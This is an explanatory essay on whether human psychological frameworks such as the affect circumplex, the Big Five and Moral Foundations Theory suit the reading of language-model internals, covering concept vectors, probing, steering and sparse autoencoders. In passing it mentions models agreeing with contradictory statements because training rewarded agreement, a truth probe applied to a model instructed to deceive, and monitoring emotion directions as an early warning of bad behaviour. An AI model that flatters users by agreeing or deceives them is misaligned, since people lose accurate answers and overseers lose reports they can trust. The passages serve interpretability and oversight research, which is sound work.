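# Should human psychological dimensions be the yardstick for reading model representations?

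## How a model's internals are compared with a human framework

A language model is a program that predicts text. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its predictions fit a very large body of mostly human writing. Developers choose the training procedure but not what the model learns from it. Interpretability research tries to find out what a model has learned, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field's methods.

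Some of this work borrows its concepts from psychology. Psychologists have long looked for small sets of dimensions that describe people, such as how pleasant a feeling is, how outgoing a person is, or which concerns affect a moral judgement. Such a set is a human framework, and the pattern it predicts among concepts is its expected structure. Researchers now look for these patterns inside language models, but disagree about whether human dimensions are a good yardstick.

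Suppose a researcher asks whether a model arranges fear, joy and calm as people do. People tend to judge joy as similar to calm because both are pleasant, and as similar to fear because both involve high arousal. To look for similar patterns in a model, the researcher first has to represent the three words as points with measurable distances between them.

### From texts to a direction

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, has 46 layers and 4,608 numbers in each activation. Each activation is therefore a point in a space of 4,608 dimensions.

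Usually no single number in the list stands for fear, since individual units tend to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for a direction in the space, meaning a particular mixture of all the numbers. A direction associated with a concept is a concept vector, and one for an emotion word is an emotion vector. The common way to get one is the difference of means:

*v*(joy) = average activation on joy texts − average activation on contrast texts

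Averaging activations over many texts is the main way this method separates an emotion from the other properties of a text. A story about joy also has a topic, such as a wedding or an exam, a length and a style. If the contrast texts share those properties on average, subtracting their average activations from those of the joy stories cancels the shared properties and leaves whatever goes with joy.

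Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied this recipe to Gemma, following an earlier study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, twelve for each combination of 100 topics and 171 emotion words. For each story, Hollowell averaged the activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion is usually clear. Hollowell then averaged the results over all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean over all 171 emotions, which gave one vector per emotion at each layer. To clean the vectors, Hollowell ran 500 emotionally neutral dialogues through the model, found the main directions along which those activations varied, and removed these directions from every emotion vector.

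A concept's vector depends on what the concept is contrasted with, which is easy to overlook. Hollowell builds a joy vector by contrasting joy with the average emotion on the list. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) subtracts one pole of a trait from the other, for instance miserable from joyful. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a moral concern such as care sometimes with the other moral concerns and sometimes with breaches of social convention. Contrasting care with disloyalty gives a different direction from contrasting it with bad manners, even if both directions are labelled "care".

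### Reading a concept and testing its effect

The vector can then serve as a probe, a simple tool that reads a concept from activations. The simplest version is a projection, which multiplies the activation by the concept vector, number by number, and adds up the results. A high score means the activation points along the vector. Yu and colleagues use projections on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. They give the model only the text of each post, then check whether posts labelled "care" score higher on the care vector than the rest. Other probes are small classifiers that learn their own weights from labelled examples.

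Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and, as Barez and colleagues recount, found many kinds of information in activations, such as syntactic categories and sentence length. The presence of this information does not by itself show that it affects the model's behavior.

Steering is the usual test for whether a direction has any effect. The researcher adds the concept vector to the activation while the model is running:

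*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the original activation and *α* sets the strength of the push, with a negative value pushing the other way. If adding the joy vector makes the model's stories more cheerful, the direction affects behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes such interventions as among the most direct ways to distinguish causation from correlation. In the reverse operation, ablation, researchers remove a component and check what changes.

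All of this starts from a concept that the researcher picked. A sparse autoencoder starts from activations alone. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each *d* is a direction the autoencoder has learned, each *f* is how strongly that feature is active on the given text, and *b* is a constant. The autoencoder is called "sparse" because training pushes most of the *f* values to zero. Since only a few features can be active at once, each tends to specialise, and many respond to something a person can recognise.

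Yu and colleagues call methods that begin with a concept "top-down" and methods like the sparse autoencoder "bottom-up". In practice the two mix. In their study, the autoencoder's training used no moral theory, but they used moral concept vectors to select which features to describe, choosing those whose directions lay closest to the vectors. Features have no names after training, so GPT-5.1 described each selected feature from the passages that activated it most in a sample of web documents.

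Sparse features can also be used to check how far a probe reads what a model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a truth probe to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a smaller Google model, which had to label statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. They ranked sparse features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and separately by how much a small change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Chance would give fewer than one, but most of the 100 features closest to the probe were still not among those the model's answer is most sensitive to.

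Removing features that were high on both rankings flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing features that were high only on the probe's ranking flipped about 6% and mainly changed the probe's own score, while removing random features flipped 1%. The gap is smaller (12.2% against 8.5%) when the rankings come from one half of the data and the test from the other half. The ordering held in every repetition, but I would be cautious about the exact figures because of that smaller gap and because this is one model on one narrow task.

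### Comparing whole sets of concepts

The question about fear, joy and calm concerns how concepts relate to one another, so the researcher needs a way to look at many vectors at once. One such method is principal component analysis, which subtracts the mean from all the emotion vectors and finds the direction along which they spread out most. This direction is the first principal component. The second is the direction perpendicular to the first that captures the most remaining spread, and so on. Each component accounts for a share of the total variance, so if the first accounts for 80%, the vectors lie nearly along a line.

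The calculation uses no human ratings, but people choose the words beforehand and name the components afterward. Hollowell names them partly by looking at which emotions sit at the two ends of each component, and partly by correlating the positions of 45 emotions with ratings that people gave the same words in the 1970s. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so Hollowell fixed in advance which emotions would count as the positive end.

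Another way is to skip the axes and compare similarities. Geng and colleagues did this for 385 personality traits. On the human side, they used millions of ratings of fictional characters by online volunteers, and counted two traits as similar if the characters who scored high on one also scored high on the other. On the model side, two traits were similar if their concept vectors in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, pointed in similar directions. This gives two square tables with a row and a column for every trait. The Mantel correlation is the ordinary correlation between matching entries of the two tables, with each pair of traits counted once:

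*r* = correlation of *H*(*i*, *j*) with *M*(*i*, *j*), over all pairs with *i* < *j*

*H* is the human table and *M* is the model's. The 385 traits form 73,920 pairs, but these are not independent observations because each trait appears in 384 of them, so a standard significance test would be misleading. Geng and colleagues instead shuffled the trait labels on the model's table 10,000 times and recomputed the correlation each time. The correlations from the shuffled tables clustered tightly around zero, while the correlation with the original labels was 0.77.

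Near-synonyms could inflate a correlation like this, since any system that has learned that "kind" and "caring" mean much the same thing will match people on that pair. The correlation was still 0.71 after the researchers removed pairs within groups of traits that people treat as almost interchangeable.

A high Mantel correlation does not identify any particular axes. Rotating the whole set of vectors leaves the angles between them unchanged, along with any table of similarities based on those angles. Two researchers could therefore agree completely on the table and still disagree about which dimensions organise it.

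### Three human frameworks and what they predict

The affect circumplex comes from *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980). Russell argued that feelings fall around a circle whose two axes are valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how activated it is). Many psychologists at the time instead described feelings with six to twelve independent factors, such as sadness, anxiety and anger. In one study, 36 students sorted 28 emotion words into eight categories and arranged the categories in a circle. Russell computed an angle for each word from the sorting. Happy was at 8°, excited at 49°, tense at 93°, miserable at 189°, sleepy at 272° and calm at 316°. Other participants grouped words by similarity, with no mention of a circle, and the result was nearly the same.

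Russell also asked 343 students how they felt that day. The first two components explained 45.8% of the variance in their answers. The rest lay outside the two dimensions or was noise, since answers to single words are not very reliable.

The circumplex predicts that a model's representations of emotions will follow a circular order, with opposites such as excitement and depression on opposite sides. The choice of axes matters less than people often assume. Russell noted that rotating them by 45° gives excitement–depression and distress–contentment, which he considered an equally good description of the same circle. A model whose leading component ran from excitement to depression would therefore still fit. *The Structure of Current Affect* (Barrett and Russell, 1999) reports that two dimensions recur in self-reports, in emotion words across many cultures and in ratings of faces, though other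 psychologists dispute how closely the data follow a circle.

The Big Five are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. They rest on the lexical hypothesis, which holds that people have everyday words for the personality differences that matter most in social life. If so, a dictionary is a reasonable place to start looking for those differences. *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) describes the history. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected almost 18,000 English terms that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. Raymond Cattell reduced the 4,500 trait terms among them to 35 variables, largely because factor analysis by hand was so laborious.

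Factor analysis looks for a few underlying variables that would explain why certain ratings rise and fall together. If people rated high on "talkative" also tend to be rated high on "assertive" and "energetic", a single factor can explain all three ratings. In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal reanalysed eight samples and found five recurring factors. Lewis Goldberg later found five again using 1,710 adjectives, which mattered because earlier studies had relied on Cattell's short list. The five factors are very broad summaries, and John and colleagues stress that they do not reduce personality to five traits. Their exact content also varies somewhat between languages.

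The expected structure in a model is five groups of traits, with traits in the same group close together. But the human factors describe how ratings vary across people, while one model's concept vectors describe how it encodes words or behaviour, so a researcher has to decide what will stand in for the people. Geng and colleagues use fictional characters for the human table but compute the model's table from the angles between vectors, so the two tables measure similarity in different ways.

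The founders of Moral Foundations Theory developed it by looking for virtues that appear in many cultures and have a plausible evolutionary explanation, rather than through factor analysis (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009, *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*). Concern for fairness, for example, fits with accounts of how cooperation between unrelated individuals could evolve. The search produced five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

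Graham and colleagues call care and fairness the "individualizing" foundations because they protect individual people, and loyalty, authority and sanctity the "binding" foundations because they hold groups together. From this, Yu and colleagues predict that care should lie closer to fairness than to authority in models. Some psychologists think that all of morality reduces to perceived harm, in which case the foundations should collapse toward a single dimension.

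### Three claims that often run together

The claim that a model "represents valence" could mean that valence is readable, so that a probe can tell pleasant texts from unpleasant ones by their activations. It could mean that the relations between emotions match human judgements, so that emotions people judge similar have similar vectors. Or it could mean that valence is one of the model's own axes, the directions that best describe how its activations vary or what drives its behaviour.

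Readability, meaning that a dimension can be decoded from a model's internals, is the easiest property to show and the least informative about how those internals are organised. Sentence length is also readable, but nobody considers it a basic dimension of a model's psychology. All five moral foundations could be readable in a model and still be arranged in a way that moral psychologists would not recognise.

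Matching relations among concepts are less likely to occur by chance, especially over hundreds of concepts. But they cover only the concepts on the list, and Geng and colleagues note that the matching geometry they found does not establish that the model uses it.

Researchers can show that the framework's dimensions are the model's own only by comparing them with other candidates. Steering along valence can show that valence has an effect, but not that it matters more than a direction nobody tried. Yu and colleagues steer with moral concept vectors and with sparse features chosen for their closeness to those vectors, so both interventions come from the theory under test. This is a sensible way to test whether the moral directions have effects, but it can't reveal a better set.

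### An example with four words

A small invented case makes the problem easier to see. Imagine a model whose activations have only three numbers, and four emotion words with these vectors:

| Word | Pleasantness | Arousal | Being watched |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| joy | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| calm | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| fear | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| gloom | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Each column averages zero, so its variance is the average of its squared values: 4 for pleasantness, 1 for arousal and 0 for being watched. The first principal component is therefore pleasantness, with 80% of the variance, and the second is arousal, with 20%. This is the structure we would expect from the circumplex, and the two components account for all the variance in the table.

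The third column is zero because the stories never varied whether the character was being watched. If every story had a value of 5 there, subtracting the grand mean would reduce it to zero. Suppose that in ordinary use the model's activations swing between 3 and −3 on this coordinate, while the emotions vary as before. Its variance would be 9, against 4 and 1 for the other two, so it would account for 64% of the total. The emotion study would have missed the largest axis in the model's ordinary activity, even if its results matched human ratings perfectly.

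The axes that appear also depend on which words are listed. If calm is removed, the distances among the other three words stay the same, but the mean moves and the leading component tilts about 17 degrees toward arousal and now explains 86% of the variance. Fear and gloom had the same score on the original leading axis, but on the new one fear is closer to joy than gloom is. A researcher who still called the axis "valence" would conclude that the model treats fear as more pleasant than gloom, even though only the word list changed. With four words that differed more in arousal than in pleasantness, arousal could be the leading axis.

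Something like this happens with the real data in Hollowell's study. The second component lines up with human arousal ratings when the analysis uses all 171 emotions, but no longer does when Hollowell refits it on only the 45 words that have those ratings. Psychologists have met the same difficulty with people. Barrett and Russell (1998), in *Independence and Bipolarity in the Structure of Current Affect*, give item selection as one reason why some studies find positive and negative feelings independent and others find them opposites.

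## The reasons for and against using human frameworks

Hollowell could describe Gemma in terms of valence and arousal because psychologists had worked out both dimensions decades earlier. Whether using them helps or misleads depends on how much a language model has in common with people, and researchers disagree about that.

### Why human dimensions might suit a language model

The main argument for using human frameworks is that training rewards a model for predicting human text, and a model does this better if it tracks the state of the writer or of the character in a story. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of an angry customer, who writes differently from a satisfied one. A model that represents anger therefore has an advantage in predicting what customers write. On this reasoning, a good predictor of human writing probably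 contains something like human emotion concepts.

Developers then train the model further to play an assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare the model to an author and the assistant to one of the author's characters. On their account, early training teaches the model a large cast of people, fictional characters and machines, and later training selects one of them and refines it. The assistant would then mostly have the kinds of traits that characters in human writing have. As evidence, they point out that models reuse what they learned in early training. For example, a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model, which only predicts text, usually still works on the assistant built from it.

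If a model's drives resemble human ones, its dangerous behaviour should have familiar causes, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Researchers can list such traits in advance, collect texts that show them and build probes to detect them. If the model's drives were entirely alien, researchers would not know which traits to list.

Marks and colleagues also admit a weakness in their evidence. Concepts that a model keeps from early training may be easier for people to interpret than concepts it learns later. If so, researchers would find mostly human-like concepts because those are the ones they can recognise. Marks and colleagues also want assistants to have some traits that few human characters have, such as comfort with shutdown or an ability to coordinate with many copies of themselves, and Big Five questionnaires have no items for these.

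Using human frameworks doesn't require believing that models have minds. *Fictionalism about Personas* defends folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires, as an effective way to predict what language models will do. It treats the persona as a fictional character that the model generates, much as readers can predict what a jealous character in a novel will do next without believing the character is real.

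Published human ratings also limit researchers' freedom to interpret a component however they like. Someone who looks at the two ends of a component and then thinks of a name for it can nearly always find a plausible one. But the people who rated emotion words in the 1970s had no stake in the results for a model, and a component's correlation with their ratings can be low. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, the paper behind Anthropic's post, ran this check on Claude before Hollowell repeated it on Gemma.

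But the ratings, though independent of the researcher, are not independent of the training text. The model was trained on a great deal of writing by people who use emotion words as the raters did, and probably on some psychology textbooks. Agreement with the ratings therefore shows mainly that the model has learned how people relate these words to one another. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find the match surprising and expect that a much simpler program for turning text into points might show something similar. They treat the result as a sanity check on their vectors, a modest use of a human framework that is hard to object to.

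Human words also help the people who oversee models. An engineer has some idea of what to look for if an alert reports rising "desperation" during a coding task, but not if it reports a change in direction 2,117. Anthropic suggests such monitoring as an early warning of bad behaviour, and adds that a human baseline makes it easier to notice where models differ from people. For example, the human comparison gave Sofroniew and colleagues a reason to look for a lasting emotional state in Claude, since people carry moods from one moment to the next. A probe they trained for this did well on test dialogues, but the passages that activated it most in ordinary documents had little to do with emotion, so they did not trust it.

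Finally, a framework makes predictions that can fail. Moral Foundations Theory, for instance, predicts which moral concerns should lie close together, but a model may represent them differently. Such a prediction is informative only if the study gives it a real chance of failing, and critics doubt that most studies do.

### A heart-rate monitor on a robot arm

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, a position paper that first appeared in 2025, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) imagine a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, and nobody would take a reading of zero to mean it had died. They think inferring a personality from a model's questionnaire answers is the same kind of mistake, which they call an ontological error (an error about what exists). The researcher treats the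 score as a measure of a human trait without first showing that the test measures that trait in models.

One argument against using human frameworks is based on how psychologists make a test. They decide which traits to measure, write items that should reflect them, and give the items to a sample from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. They then use factor analysis to find which items go together, and rewrite or drop items until the test works. A score gets its meaning from this process. When a model takes the test, the items may no longer relate to the trait in the same way. The trait may also not exist in the model, since it summarises regularities in the lives of people with bodies and social ties.

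The formal version of the worry is a failure of measurement invariance. Suppose a personality test includes the item "I go to a lot of parties", with answers from 1 to 5, and psychologists give it to students and to nurses who work nights. A student and a nurse could be equally outgoing, yet the student answers 4 and the nurse answers 2, because the nurse is at work when the parties happen. Anyone who compares the averages will conclude that nurses are introverts. A simple model of the answer is

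*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*

where *X* is the answer, *ξ* is how extraverted the person really is, and *λ*, the loading, is how strongly the answer depends on extraversion. The baseline *α* is lower for the nurses, and *ε* covers everything else. Now suppose soldiers take the test, and their officers order them to attend every party. Their answers hardly depend on extraversion, so *λ* is close to zero and the item says almost nothing about how outgoing a soldier is.

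Measurement invariance holds if people with the same level of a trait give the same distribution of answers regardless of group. Psychologists also test three weaker conditions. Configural invariance requires the same items to go with the same factors in each group, metric invariance adds equal loadings, and scalar invariance adds equal baselines. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2026), Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, argues that researchers need at least scalar invariance, or its equivalent for ranked answers, before they compare the average scores of people and models.

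Sühr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a test item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, which is meant to measure open-mindedness. The item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 when GPT-4 took the whole test 100 times. Open-mindedness therefore accounts for 36% of the variation in people's answers (the square of the loading), but only about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's. Sühr and colleagues conclude that the item cannot measure GPT-4's personality, whether because the item is flawed or because GPT-4 has no open-mindedness to measure.

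The example is less decisive than it looks because the 470 people differed in personality, while the 100 runs came from one model and differed mainly because the model picks words partly at random. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items, so those items had to be left out. One would expect low loadings from 100 near-copies of a single respondent. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is disputable, but they report that invariance also failed when they had models answer as various characters. Other factor analyses of models' answers have also failed.

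Their complaint about weak tests seems stronger, and it applies beyond questionnaires. Suppose a study finds that a model's average Big Five scores are close to human averages. On a scale from 1 to 5, human averages in one reference sample ran from 2.89 to 3.66, near the middle. Many tests also word some items in reverse, so a model that gives the same answer to everything can land near the middle too. The study would then report a "human-like personality" in a system that has none. Sühr and colleagues compare this to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a classifier relies on. The maps looked convincing until researchers found that networks with random weights produced similar ones.

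The same test applies to emotion vectors. If a simple program that arranges words by how people use them also yields valence and arousal, finding those two axes in Claude reveals little about Claude in particular. Researchers learn more by testing a prediction that the simple program would get wrong.

### The same name for different things

The jingle fallacy is the mistake of treating two things as the same because they share a name. Lin's example is conscientiousness. In a person, it includes self-discipline, the effort of finishing dull work. A language model might give well-organised answers and follow instructions carefully, but neither requires effort. If both are called "conscientiousness", readers will tend to assume that what psychologists know about conscientious people also holds for the model.

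Lin proposes three kinds of label, each requiring more evidence than the one before. The last column of the table extends this rule to a vector derived from stories about joy.

| Label | When to use it | Lin's example | For a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | By default | response-organization tendency | joy-story direction |
| Analogue | After arguing which parts of the human theory carry over | conscientiousness-analogous response patterns | joy-analogous direction |
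| Human | After showing that the measurements are equivalent | conscientiousness | joy |

Even without the comparison to people, interpretability research has a jingle problem, in which one name is used for different things. Yu and colleagues get two different directions for care, depending on which contrast they use. Labels that state the contrast, such as "care minus other foundations", would distinguish them.

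Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", roughly an analogue label. By this they mean patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on people under the influence of an emotion, and they stress that the mechanisms may be quite different. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think even this goes too far. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, they point out that fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, often for some time. They find no comparable changes in Claude and would describe the vectors as abstract representations of what emotion words mean.

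The operational labels that Lin's rule requires are clumsy, and overseers lose some of the benefit of familiar words. "The direction from stories about desperate characters" is more accurate than "desperation" but would make a poor warning. A reasonable compromise is to use the short name in daily work and give the operational definition wherever someone draws a conclusion from it.

### From questionnaires to activations

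Most of the critics' evidence comes from models' answers to researchers' questions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review for the *Annual Review of Psychology*, gives the example of a set of moral dilemmas in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. Some models also agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts, partly because training has rewarded agreement.

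These particular faults mostly disappear when a researcher reads activations from stories, because there are no answer options to relabel and no statements to agree with. Random word choice also has no effect, since the same text in the same open model gives practically the same activations every time. Lin warns that models may have memorised well-known questionnaires, but memorisation matters less when the texts are new.

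But concept vectors are still sensitive to wording in another way, because they depend on the texts used to compute them. Claude wrote all of Hollowell's stories, so the vectors reflect how Claude depicts a joyful or frightened character on request. If these depictions are stereotyped, the emotions may look more clearly separated than they would in letters or diaries.

Stable readings don't guarantee that a human framework suits a model. Lin's review describes a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which gives the same maximum reading every time and reveals little about the water. Similarly, a projection onto a joy vector produces a number for any text, even one unrelated to joy, such as a tax form.

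The objection that a trait may not exist in models still fully applies, because measuring a direction precisely does not show that it functions in a model as joy does in a person. Measurement invariance is harder to apply to models, since its definition requires many individuals who differ in the trait, and Geng and colleagues' trait vectors all come from one model. Comparing the similarities among these vectors with those among human traits tests whether the traits have a similar arrangement, which most closely resembles testing for configural invariance. This comparison cannot support a claim that the model is more agreeable than the average person.

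In one respect, activations offer better evidence than questionnaires can. Lin, like Sühr and colleagues, uses a definition from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and others, in which a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the score. Researchers can't directly raise a person's extraversion, but they can change a model or its input and measure the effect. Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the stated dose of a painkiller in a user's message, and the reading on the "afraid" vector rose as the dose became dangerous. Steering tests whether changing the direction also changes behaviour. Neither result proves that "afraid" is the right name, but either could have been evidence against it.

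Lin notes that a failure to find the expected structure can also mean that the method suits the model badly. In one study Lin cites, an adapted association test correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the model later wrote, whereas models' explicit self-descriptions often predict their behaviour poorly. So five factors could be missing from a model's answers but present in its activations.

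### Psychologists disagree about emotions too

Human frameworks for describing emotion are themselves unsettled. The affect circumplex puts fear and anger close together because both are unpleasant and high in arousal, yet fear tends to make people retreat and anger tends to make them attack. Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner argued in 2017 that describing emotional experience takes many more categories. They asked people how 2,185 short videos made them feel and found 27 distinct kinds of experience, with blurred boundaries between them. Labels such as amusement captured the reports better than valence and arousal did.

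If Cowen and Keltner are right that human emotions vary along some two dozen dimensions, a model whose emotion representations had about that many would resemble people more than a model with only two. A researcher who stopped after finding valence and arousal would miss the difference.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, who wrote with Russell on the two dimensions in the 1990s, later raised a different objection. Barrett still treats valence and arousal as basic features of feeling, but denies that fear or anger has its own fixed pattern in the brain or body. On this constructionist view, the brain assembles each instance of fear from general ingredients, including learned concepts, so two instances may have little in common physically.

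Goldenberg and Gross argue against treating the emotion vectors as emotions. They cite a review of neuroimaging studies by Kristen Lindquist and colleagues, which found that no emotion category consistently and specifically activated its own brain regions. Since the brain activity behind an emotion seems to vary in people, they think a single, consistent fear vector looks more like the learned meaning of a word than like an emotion.

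Part of that consistency comes from the method, because each of Hollowell's vectors is an average over 1,200 stories, and an average can be computed however much the stories differ. To find out whether fear has one pattern in the model or many, a researcher would have to look at how the individual stories scatter around the average. The comparison with brains is also inexact, because the neuroimaging results concern regions in many different people, while a vector is a pattern across thousands of numbers in one model. A constructionist might even expect a language model to have good emotion concepts, since people learn many of theirs through language. On Barrett's account, the model would still lack the bodily feeling that people use those concepts to interpret.

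### The Big Five away from home

The case for the Big Five across cultures is fairly strong. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* calls the five factors near-universal because they describe people in most of the languages and cultures that psychologists have studied. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* cites a survey of 19 countries in which a short questionnaire showed good configural and acceptable metric invariance, but not full scalar invariance. This means that the factors and their loadings were similar across countries, but average scores could not be safely compared. The questionnaire was also more reliable in countries with higher educational achievement, so it may partly measure how used people are to answering questionnaires.

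*How universal is the Big Five?* (Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues, 2013) tested the five-factor model of personality among the Tsimane, a population very different from the usual samples. The Tsimane forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon, and most of them could not read. When 632 adults answered a translation of a standard 44-item questionnaire, the researchers found no robust support for five factors. Another 430 adults rated their spouses, and those ratings didn't provide robust support either. Removing the reverse-worded items produced factors that suggested extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, but the overall fit stayed poor.

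The fit was no better among Tsimane who had been to school or spoke Spanish, which counts against unfamiliarity with questionnaires as the explanation. Gurven and colleagues instead describe two main factors, which *Personality traits across countries* summarises as pro-sociality and industriousness. They suggest that the two reflect conditions common in small societies. However, dropping reverse-worded items improved the fit, which suggests that the questionnaire was part of the problem. Researchers who give such tests to language models face the same uncertainty about whether a poor fit comes from the test or the subject.

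### Importing a scale or building one

Gurven and colleagues translated a questionnaire made elsewhere and checked whether its structure held in the population they studied. This method can show that the five factors are missing and that the 44 items group differently, but it cannot reveal a trait that none of the items measure. The alternative is to build a scale locally, starting from how people in that population describe one another.

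When Fanny Cheung and colleagues began developing the Chinese Personality Assessment Inventory around 1990, they used concepts from existing psychology but also collected descriptions of people from sources such as Chinese novels and proverbs. In the version for adolescents, 25 personality scales form four factors. *The Contributions of Indigenous Personality and Parenting Style to Life Satisfaction Development* relates three of them to the Big Five: social potency to extraversion and openness, dependability to conscientiousness, and emotional stability to neuroticism.

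The remaining factor, interpersonal relatedness, covers keeping harmony, fulfilling obligations to family and *renqing*, the exchange of favours within relationships. *West Meets East in a New Two-Polarities Model of Personality* adds knowing one's proper place and respecting tradition. A translated Big Five test would not have shown this factor, because nobody had written enough items for it.

Interpersonal relatedness also appeared outside China. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review, reports that an English version of the inventory reproduced the four factors in samples from Singapore and the United States, with interpersonal relatedness again separate from the Big Five. The search in China may therefore have found something that Western lists had missed in Western populations too. But internal consistency was low in those samples, meaning that answers to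 items in the same scale were only weakly related. The review also found no studies of the inventory's invariance, which is whether it measures the same traits in the same way across cultures. The inventory needs these checks abroad just as a scale built in America does.

Adjectives used to describe human personality can reveal a different structure in another species. King and Figueredo (1997), in *The Five-Factor Model plus Dominance in Chimpanzee Personality*, had keepers, volunteers and researchers rate 100 zoo chimpanzees on 43 adjectives. According to Weiss, King took 41 of them from Goldberg's list for people. Factor analysis gave six factors. Five resembled the Big Five, and the largest was dominance, which concerned competitive prowess. The ratings revealed this additional factor because the researchers did not force them into five factors.

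Even this finding could be partly due to the list of items. *Dominance in Human Personality Space and in Hominoid Phylogeny*, a draft manuscript about a later ape questionnaire, warns that the questionnaire includes items such as "dominant", "submissive" and "bullying", with descriptions that refer to competition. Several items about competition will tend to produce a competition factor. The manuscript suggests rating people on the ape questionnaire to see whether the Big Five or something else appears.

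Chimpanzee researchers are still arguing about what the factor names mean. In 2026 Michael Minkov objected that the Big Five do not describe great apes well, since many traits go with different factors in apes and in people. Weiss, who has long worked on these questionnaires, replied in *On Great Ape Personality Structure* (2026) that nobody had claimed the factors were identical. King and Figueredo had already noted that "lazy" changes meaning. In people it suggests irresponsibility and counts against conscientiousness, but raters seem to use it for low activity in chimpanzees, which counts against extraversion. Assuming that the word measures the same trait in both species would be an example of the jingle fallacy.

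Weiss compares a label such as "extraversion" to "forelimb", which covers arms, wings and flippers, and regards factor labels as hypotheses. Weiss uses the human name from the start and expects to revise it, whereas Lin would hold it back until someone had shown equivalence. Weiss's practice is easier to defend for apes than for language models, because common descent gives a reason to expect related traits in chimpanzees and people, as it does for forelimbs. For a language model, the reason would have to be its training on human text, and how far that training produces related traits is disputed.

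Later chimpanzee studies found dominance, extraversion, conscientiousness and agreeableness, but did not at first find neuroticism or openness. Researchers blamed the questionnaire and added items for the two missing factors, which Weiss describes as partly successful. The first questionnaire may have had too few items on these traits, but a sceptic could answer that adding enough neuroticism items will eventually produce a neuroticism factor.

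Scales built for the species being studied offer a way past this stalemate, and they often recover part of the structure found with scales imported from another species. *Sex differences in longitudinal personality stability in chimpanzees* describes a questionnaire that Hani Freeman and colleagues based on catalogues of chimpanzee behaviour, earlier research and expert knowledge. Its six factors include dominance, extraversion, openness and agreeableness. Jana Uher and Elisabetta Visalberghi built a measure for brown capuchin monkeys from the monkeys' behaviour, and Weiss reports that its five factors were remarkably similar to those from an imported questionnaire in a separate sample.

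The capuchin result is more persuasive than Freeman's because Freeman's list drew partly on earlier personality research, which may explain some of the agreement. Researchers who study language models will find it hard to get results that are independent of human frameworks. Even if they start from activations alone, the model learned from human writing, and whoever names the directions it uses will probably choose human words.

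## Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5: valence and arousal appear

In a study Anthropic published in April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues computed emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that the two leading directions among the vectors roughly matched valence and arousal, as the affect circumplex predicts. They also tested whether the vectors respond to situations that never name an emotion, and whether steering with them changes what Claude prefers to do.

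### From stories to vectors

The study used 171 emotion words and 100 topics, with twelve stories for each pairing, a design Hollowell later copied. The words run from "afraid" to "worthless", and the topics are mostly everyday situations, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence or a chef who receives a harsh review. Claude wrote the stories, each about one paragraph long and featuring a character who feels the emotion.

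The prompt banned the emotion word and any direct synonym, so Claude had to convey the feeling through behaviour, body language, dialogue, thoughts and setting. Without the ban, a vector for "desperate" might have detected little more than the word "desperate". In one of the "desperate" stories, a freelancer whose rent cheque has bounced takes his games console and headphones to a pawn shop. In one of the "calm" stories, a man reads that a flood at the office has ruined his surprise party, and gets on with his reports. The researchers read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that the feeling came across. Hollowell later generated new stories with the same prompt and read 300. None broke the ban, and 298 clearly showed the intended emotion.

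The team ran the stories back through Claude and computed the vectors with the method Hollowell later used for Gemma. They averaged activations from the 50th token onward and subtracted the mean across emotions. Because the raw vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, they also removed the leading components of Claude's activations on neutral dialogues, enough to account for half of their variance. The main findings held without this step. Most of the results come from a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

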